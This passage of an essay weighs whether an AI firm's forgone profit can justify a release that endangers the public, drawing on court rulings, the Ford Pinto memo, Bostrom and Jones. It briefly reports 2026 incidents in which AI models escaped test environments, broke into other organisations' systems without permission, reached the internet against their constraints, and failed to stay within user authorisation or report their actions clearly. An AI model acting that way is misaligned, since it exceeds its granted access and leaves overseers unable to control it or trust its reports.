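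Hurka's rule for wars has the same asymmetry, because it counts economic harm against a war but not economic gain in its favour. The asymmetry is easier to defend in a safety policy. A fire code can list the ways a building can burn and still let the cost of sprinklers affect how many the owner must install. To find out whether forgone profit matters, we need to look at what firms must do once they have identified a danger.

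SB 53 leaves this largely to the firms. They must publish a framework and follow it, but the law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and it does not specify how unlikely a disaster must be before the risk stops being "material". The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and the investors would lose 200,000 times that by waiting. In the act's opening findings, the legislators wrote that intervention should balance the technology's benefits against its risks, and that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. The legislators evidently considered costs when deciding how strict to be, but gave firms no rule for weighing profit against deaths.

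OpenAI's policy is stricter as written. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the policy states no exception for very expensive halts. When OpenAI describes how it decides whether to accept a remaining risk, it mentions the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, but not revenue. Constantin reports that new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the company needs, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that its requirements slow down releases. But a company can accept such costs and still think cost matters, and it can rewrite the policy if the costs grow.

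### When officials may consider cost

Legislators sometimes tell officials to ignore cost. The American Clean Air Act instructs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency could not consider what it would cost industry to meet these limits. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that Congress had mentioned costs explicitly elsewhere in the act, and would not have used vague words about health to grant a power as important as considering them.

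The industry had argued that very strict limits could close factories and impoverish workers, harming the health the limits were meant to protect. This is Keeney's argument about deaths from lost income. Scalia called it "unquestionably true", but thought Congress had known about the problem and dealt with it in other provisions, such as those letting states consider cost when they choose how to meet the limits. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the act does not require the agency to eliminate every risk. The exclusion of cost therefore applies to one decision within a larger scheme, and it does not imply that no amount of money is worth the smallest danger.

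The European Union's Court of First Instance took a similar position on medicines in *Artegodan v. Commission* (2002). The European Commission had ordered several appetite suppressants withdrawn from sale, and their manufacturers challenged the order. The court held that protecting public health must take precedence over economic considerations, so authorities deciding whether to withdraw a drug must consider only health. It based this on a general principle of European law, which it linked to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious danger before science has fully established it.

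The manufacturers nevertheless won. The court found that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal and that, in any case, there was no new scientific evidence against the drugs. Health took priority over money, but not every suspicion of harm was enough to justify a ban.

*Artegodan* is the nearest legal counterpart to a restrictive view of relevant goods. Under that ruling, a manufacturer may defend a drug with dangerous side effects by citing the patients it cures, but not its sales or its employees' jobs. If regulators assessed the delay case this way, the firm could cite no relevant benefit, because its system would cure nobody during the year. The comparison is imperfect because patients usually face a drug's dangers for the sake of their own health, while most people the release would endanger gain nothing from it.

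A second type of rule considers cost only to decide whether a precaution is possible. American workplace law requires the government to set the standard for toxic substances that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), cotton companies argued that the government also had to show that the benefits of limiting cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease, were reasonable in relation to the costs. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice William Brennan took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it placed workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

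The government had found that the industry as a whole could afford the limits, though some weaker employers might close, and that finding was enough. By that standard, a firm that could lose $200 billion and survive would have to wait, however few deaths the delay prevented. Cost would make no difference until it threatened the industry, when it could be decisive. The standard is hard to reconcile with either excluding money or counting it at a fixed rate. It makes more sense as a rule for workers who need both the protection and the industry that employs them. In the delay case, the public does not depend on the firm in that way.

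A feasibility rule could still require enormous spending on trivial risks. The Supreme Court had limited this a year earlier in a case about benzene. The leading opinion required the agency to find a significant risk before regulating. According to that opinion, a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a 1 in 1,000 chance from breathing petrol fumes is. The danger to each person in the delay case falls between these figures, at 1 in 10,000 if it is confined to the residents of one city or 1 in 8 million if it is spread across everyone on Earth.

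Other laws require officials to consider cost. The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power stations if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding without considering cost, and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was unreasonable. Scalia, who again wrote the opinion, thought nobody would call a rule appropriate if it imposed billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of benefits. The agency had to consider cost, but it did not have to put a price on every benefit. The four dissenters agreed that cost mattered but thought the agency had done enough by considering it later, when setting the limits.

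The estimates in *Michigan* again raise the question of which goods are relevant. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, and it could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves. But the same equipment would also remove soot and other pollution that the rule did not target, which raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The majority did not decide whether the agency could have counted these extra benefits. Hurka and McMahan disagree about much the same question in war, which is whether good effects outside an act's justifying purpose can help justify it.

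Scalia's two opinions reach opposite conclusions about cost under the same act because Congress worded its provisions differently, which is a good reason not to treat either case as evidence of what morality requires. A judge who thinks profit can never justify a death must still apply "appropriate" as Congress meant it, and one who thinks enough money can justify any death must still apply "requisite to protect the public health".

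In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow airport complained that night flights disturbed their sleep and violated their right to respect for their homes and private lives. The European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that the government could weigh this right against the economic benefits of the flights, and that it had not violated the right. The European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with private life for the sake of a country's economic well-being, and the court gave governments considerable freedom in deciding how to weigh the two. It also noted that few people suffered badly from the noise and that residents could sell their homes without a loss.

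*Hatton* may support counting investors' losses, because it allowed airlines' commercial interests to count against a human right, but the harm in that case was lost sleep. The Convention's article on the right to life has no exception for economic well-being, although the court has held that a state's duty to protect lives must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. This fits the idea that economic gains can offset some types of harm but not others. It fits a permissive view equally well, since lost sleep is much less serious than death on any view.

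### The Ford Pinto

In all these court cases, officials were deciding how strictly to control other people's activities. The firm in the delay case, however, would be creating the danger itself. The best-known case of a company weighing deaths against money in that position involves the Ford Pinto, a small car first sold in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle and could rupture in a rear-end collision.

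According to the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The journalist Mark Dowie made this account famous in *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article in the magazine *Mother Jones* that drew on a memorandum by two Ford employees. The memorandum compared these figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
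| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits come to $49.5 million, a little over a third of the cost. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz examined the document's purpose in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote it in 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale, and sent it to the federal road safety agency to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks that every manufacturer would sell in the United States in a year. The agency had supplied the $200,000 figure, which represented the cost of a death to society, not what Ford expected to pay in damages.

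Schwartz also found that Dowie's estimate of at least 500 deaths was far too high. A federal investigation counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. Putting the tank behind the axle was common in American cars at the time. The Pinto's overall safety record was about average for small cars, though Schwartz accepted that its record for rear-end fires was worse than average.

The lawsuit that made the Pinto notorious, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, arose from a 1972 crash in which another car struck a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto's driver, Lily Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result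 in 1981. According to Schwartz, the judge did not allow the plaintiffs to use the famous memorandum to support punitive damages.

Correcting the story does not clear Ford. The appeal court cited evidence that crash tests had revealed the danger, and that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. It condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The verdict therefore did not depend on the memorandum, and it is some evidence that people think it wrong to leave drivers in danger to save a few dollars per car. However, we can't tell from it whether the jurors thought money should never count or that $15.30 was far too little to justify the danger.

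The result of the memorandum's calculation depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Ford used the calculation to oppose the rule, but it would support the rule at the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. At that value, preventing 180 deaths is worth about $2.6 billion. The modifications would cost about $1 billion in today's money, since prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973.

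### Legal liability and moral permission

Schwartz noticed a tension in the law that punished Ford. American courts often judge a product's design by comparing its dangers with the cost of reducing them, which is close to the balancing that the appeal court condemned. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula, under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Juries rarely hear negligence explained this way, but economists and many legal scholars regard the formula as the best summary of it.

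In the delay case, the precaution costs about fourteen times the expected harm, so under Hand's formula the firm would not be negligent if it released the system. In Ford's memorandum, the cost of safety was less than three times the benefit. But Hand's formula has no threshold. It treats a death the firm causes as equivalent to any other loss of the same value, which threshold deontologists deny. Using it to show the release is morally permissible would assume they are wrong.

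Courts have practical reasons for such a test that have little to do with whether profit can justify a death. They need a standard that thousands of companies can apply, and they expect those who cause harm to pay for much of it afterwards. But in a large enough disaster, even full liability would leave investors bearing almost none of the cost. If 10 million people died, compensation at $14 million each would come to $140 trillion. A firm worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt after paying less than 1 per cent of that, and its shareholders would normally lose only what their shares were worth. Their expected loss from a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankruptcy would be $100 million, against a gain of $200 billion from releasing early.

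## What a slowdown by an AI firm would cost, and which costs could count

The $200 billion in the delay case is invented, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both held back work on new models for safety reasons. There appears to be no public estimate of how much revenue, market value or how many jobs either firm lost as a result. Their finances give some idea of the scale. They also bear on how much of a firm's loss from waiting is another firm's gain, which the delay case has so far left out.

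### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the training that prepares models for release stopped for two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

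OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During its review, the company used AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access.

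OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. The announcement did not include a figure for the lost sales.

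A badly configured test left four of Anthropic's models connected to the internet, where they entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training for the next Claude model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic's share filing in October had already disclosed an anti-theft delay of more than a month to a new model, but it is unclear whether this was the same delay.

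No binding pledge required Anthropic to do this. Its first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that promise in February 2026 with goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Under the new policy, as the newsletter Memorandum describes it, Anthropic would pause only if it were at the frontier and there were a material risk of catastrophe. It could therefore continue despite such a risk if it were not at the frontier.

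Anthropic is legally free to be more cautious than its policy requires. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors may therefore give up some profit for safety, but the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest.

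### What the pauses may have cost

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so its finances are unusually well documented. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without counting stock options and similar securities. The shares opened the next day at a price that implied a valuation of about $2 trillion. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, and by the end of October the company was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year.

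Most of these figures come from the company's filings or from public trading, but others are less reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that investors had asked for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion. They were reportedly worried about nervous markets, too much money already in AI, opposition to data centres and when the big technology companies would profit, but safety pauses were not among the reported worries. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish comparable accounts.

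Anthropic warns in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a good reason to take the warning seriously: more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. An AI firm that stopped releasing models would soon have little that customers wanted to buy.

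A six-week delay would cost much less. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion during October. Suppose growth continues at that pace, depends entirely on new models, and now arrives six weeks late. Annualized revenue would then be about $14 billion lower than otherwise, and the company would lose about that much revenue over a year. Its profit would fall by less. At its third-quarter operating margin, which was 11 per cent by one adjusted measure, the lost profit would be about $1.5 billion, although it could be much larger because many of the company's computing bills don't vary with sales. Even $14 billion equals only about 1,000 lives at a VSL of $14 million. If the delay removed a danger like the one in the delay case, counting the losses in full would not come close to justifying release at a threshold of ten to one.

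The stock market shows no sign of a heavy loss either. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent, at $99, on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $130 billion. Shares move for many reasons, and the October filing may have prepared buyers for the news, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays. But a manager could not cite this pause as evidence that a short one would wipe out shareholders' savings.

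The delay also put no one out of work, as far as is known. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models stayed on sale and more than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security projects. A longer pause could lead to job losses. For OpenAI, the clearest financial consequence may be a later stock market listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the postponement to safety concerns, while Yeni Şafak says the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Either way, OpenAI's shareholders have to wait longer to sell easily, but they still own their shares.

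### Destroyed, delayed or moved elsewhere

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing over the next two decades, with about $70 billion due within a year. Most of this money is owed whether or not the firm delays its next release, so it is not a cost of delay, though a firm in that position may feel that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on the release. But a delay can waste the use of the chips, which grow obsolete while idle. Six weeks of the coming year's bill is about $8 billion, and only part of that would pay for the postponed training. The firm can also use the chips during the delay to serve customers or to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

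The exception is a delay so long that the firm cannot pay its suppliers and lenders. They would then lose money too, and their losses could spread. This would be a much better argument for release than a missed year of profit, but its strength would depend on the resulting hardship, not the size of the contracts.

A slowdown delays some profits rather than eliminating them. If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, a firm worth $2 trillion loses about $180 billion in value when all its future profits arrive a year later than expected. The $200 billion in the delay case is therefore not absurd for a company of Anthropic's size. The firm in this example keeps its products, factories and customers, and its shares lose value only because investors must wait longer for the profits. A firm that kept selling its existing models would lose less, because only some of its profits would be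 late.

Other forgone profit goes to competitors. If one firm withholds a new model, many of its customers will buy from another firm, whose investors gain much of what the first firm's investors lose. Some people have a stake in both firms. Alphabet is a large shareholder in Anthropic and also competes with it through Google, so a saver with Alphabet shares may lose from Anthropic's delay through Alphabet's stake and gain through Google's sales.

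People who want to count money in full also have to count a rival's profit as a good effect of waiting. Suppose the $200 billion in the delay case consists of $20 billion of equipment that becomes obsolete, $30 billion lost because profits arrive late, and $150 billion of profit that passes to rivals. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, the rivals' gain cancels the firm's $150 billion loss. The remaining net loss of $50 billion is equivalent to about 3,600 deaths, so full counting no longer permits release at a ten-to-one threshold. The managers could count only their own shareholders, but they would then need to defend favouring them while endangering strangers.

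If every firm pauses at once, no competitor can take the $150 billion. Customers may buy the new systems a year later instead, in which case most of the industry's profit is delayed rather than lost. If they permanently spend the money on something else, AI investors lose that profit, though other businesses may gain. Customers also lose more than in a pause by one firm, because they cannot turn to a competitor. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created in the United States since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, the investors' lost profit would be a small part of the total loss from an industry-wide pause.

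A firm that pauses alone may lose a great deal of money while the public loses very little. If the whole industry pauses, no firm has to fall behind its competitors, but the public has to wait for any benefits from the new systems.

### Treatments that arrive late

Some of that good may be medical. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that powerful AI working with humans "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If he is right, some people would die because of a delay, from diseases that could otherwise have been cured.

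These people have much stronger claims than the investors because each stands to lose her life. Even limited aggregationists can therefore add these claims together, and someone who gives no weight to money can still count them.

A slowdown could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually lead to treatments that prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, or 600,000 a year. Pushing the whole schedule back by a year would then result in 600,000 more deaths in total, however gradually hospitals adopted the treatments. That is 600 times the 1,000 expected deaths in the delay case, which easily passes Nagel's threshold of fifty to one, but it is fewer than the 800,000 expected deaths in the extinction version.

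However, one firm's delay would hardly push back the whole schedule. Medical researchers could still use existing models and other companies' new ones, and treatments would still need trials, which take years whatever model designed the drug. If the delay held up medicine by a day, about 1,600 lives would be lost on the same assumptions, too few to meet a threshold of ten to one. If it held up medicine by a week, about 11,500 would be lost, which is enough. A firm that wants to justify a release this way therefore needs evidence of what its own system would add, not just general hopes for AI. It would also have to explain why it could not give the system only to medical researchers, under supervision.

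### Bostrom on delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used two standpoints to assess how much is lost through delay, with very different results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated how many lives a civilisation could support if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing the potential for a hundred trillion human lives.

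Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same ratio, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk would justify waiting 100,000 years, far longer than a one-year slowdown.

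That argument depends on counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asked what would be best for people who are already alive. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities.) He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of her illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now living will die anyway without better medicine. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill her or let her live another 1,400. Going ahead increases her life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below

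1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk would be 20 per cent if success gave her 50 years instead of 40, and about 2.4 per cent if it gave her 41.

The formula also compares going ahead with never going ahead, while a firm considering a delay must compare releasing this year with releasing next year. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would save all of them, a year's wait would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points. In the extinction version of the delay case, the risk is only 0.01 per cent, so waiting would prevent 800,000 expected deaths and allow 60 million. At that ratio of 75 to one, release would meet even Nagel's threshold. Even so, under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach the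 capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most productive. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The surgery comparison avoids one complaint against the investors, since the people who run the risk also stand to benefit. But a surgeon asks the patient first, and people differ in what they have to gain. An 85-year-old may have no other hope of living much longer, while her granddaughter can wait ten years for a safer version. The comparison could also justify a release only by the years of life gained, so it doesn't support releasing a system that earns its owners $200 billion but cures nobody.

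### Jones on growth and risk

The economist Charles Jones examined a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with higher consumption as the main benefit. In his simplest model, society decides for how many years, *T*, to use a form of AI that makes consumption grow quickly but might end humanity in any given year. It chooses *T* to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

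The left-hand part is the probability of surviving *T* years when the annual risk is δ. The right-hand part is how well off people are after their consumption has grown from *c*₀ at a rate of *g* a year. Continuing is worthwhile until the benefit of another year's growth is less than the expected loss from another year's risk.

The answer depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. Jones measures this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. With growth of 10 per cent a year, an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, and a year of life initially worth six times a year's consumption, the model gives these results.

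| Curvature γ | Years of using the AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times as high |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 times as high |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.3 times as high |

Changing one number, which economists find hard to measure, thus reduces a one-in-three gamble with human survival to a small one. Many economists would consider 2 a reasonable value for that number. The same reasoning weakens the argument on behalf of the comfortable savers in the delay case, because another $2,000 would improve their well-being very little.

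Jones finds that if AI would also reduce mortality, people should accept much larger risks, even when γ is 2 or 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra spending does, since someone with plenty of money may still very much want to be alive. If success doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, any risk below 50 per cent would be worth taking on a simple calculation of expected years of life. This is another reason why treatments make a stronger case than profit.

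But Jones's model includes no moral constraint on endangering others. It treats humanity as one person deciding about her own future, so nobody endangers anyone else and everyone shares in the growth. A firm whose profits go to one person in 80 could use the model to show that people might want AI badly enough to take a risk, but not that the firm is permitted to take that risk on their behalf.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

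Amodei gave his reasons in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI is improving faster than researchers' understanding of how to control it, so time is valuable in itself. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his belief that spending even one or two more years on alignment research before models become critically capable "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Alignment research aims to get AI systems to behave as people intend.

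The argument depends on what developers do with the time. In the delay case, a year of work removes the danger completely, which no real firm can promise. OpenAI's 11-day pause led to real repairs, but Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks after training resumed, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several more vulnerabilities in the company's systems. If a year's wait removed only half the danger in the delay case, it would prevent 500 expected deaths instead of 1,000, and each death prevented would cost the investors $400 million. That higher cost matters to everyone except those who exclude money from the comparison.

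Amodei gives much of the case against going further. In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He would stop if he came to believe otherwise. His reasons concern political freedom, people's health and wealth, and the chance that if one developer slowed down, another would create the same danger. He doesn't mention investors, and each of his reasons could count toward a threshold on grounds that have little to do with profit.

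That last worry is the most serious objection to slowing down alone. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic conceded in its filing that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a short delay of its own.

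Amodei wants a law binding every developer, under which the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He also called for compulsory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, according to InfoCity's Russian-language news report *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). But an American law would not bind a Chinese developer. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, several of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. A 90-day pause would use up most of that lead.

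### Profit as a means to safety

Someone who gives investors' losses no weight might still care about profit for what it makes possible. A profitable firm can hire safety researchers and stay ahead of less careful rivals. If its profit saves lives in either way, those lives count toward the threshold, but the firm has to show that the profit saves them.

Anthropic does not need an early release to fund the work of the 100 or so employees it moved to safety and security. If each costs $1 million a year, paying them all takes less than a thousandth of the $146.6 billion the company has in cash and other assets it can readily sell. A smaller firm might be unable to pay for safety research without this year's sales. Even then, it could count only the deaths that the research would prevent, and it would first have to look for lenders, donors or a government to pay instead.

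The claim about staying ahead is harder to dismiss. Suppose a careless rival plans to release a system with a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and the firm can make the rival give up by releasing its own system early. The early release would cause 1,000 expected deaths and avert 3,000, so a consequentialist would go ahead with it. If the threshold is ten deaths averted for each one caused, the firm would still have to wait, as it would on Nozick's view of rights. The rival is also unlikely to give up so readily. If there is a one in four chance that it does, the early release averts 750 expected deaths, fewer than it causes.

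There is little evidence that one firm's lead makes other firms more careful. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long. A firm that endangers the public to gain the lead may lose it before it becomes useful. Every developer can also describe itself as the careful one, and after the pauses of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic could do so with some justification. If each released early to keep the other from leading, the public would bear the risks of both releases, and neither firm would have made the other safer.

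Anthropic's February policy has a related weakness. If every developer promised to pause only when it was in the lead, at most one would have to pause at any time, and it might be free to resume as soon as a rival overtook it. The rule makes sense for a firm that fears its pause would achieve nothing, but it offers the public little protection in a close race.

### The costs compared

The table shows the delay case under each of the three ways of treating money, with the investors' $200 billion divided as before. The assumptions are that 50,000 workers together lose $5 billion in wages, that dollars convert into deaths at a VSL of $14 million, and that the firm must avert ten deaths for each one it causes, or 10,000 in all. Profit that would pay for safety work has no row because it counts only through the deaths that the work prevents.

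| Cost of waiting | Money excluded | Money at a tenth | Money in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment made obsolete, $20 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit that arrives late, $30 billion | Nothing | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Profit that passes to rivals, $150 billion | Nothing | Nothing, as rivals gain the same amount | Nothing, as rivals gain the same amount |
| Jobs, $5 billion in wages | Only resulting hardship and early deaths | $0.5 billion, plus any hardship | $5 billion |
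| Total in money | Nothing | $5.5 billion | $55 billion |
| Equivalent number of deaths averted | 0 | About 390 | About 3,900 |
| Patients the system would also have to save | 10,000 | About 9,600 | About 6,100 |
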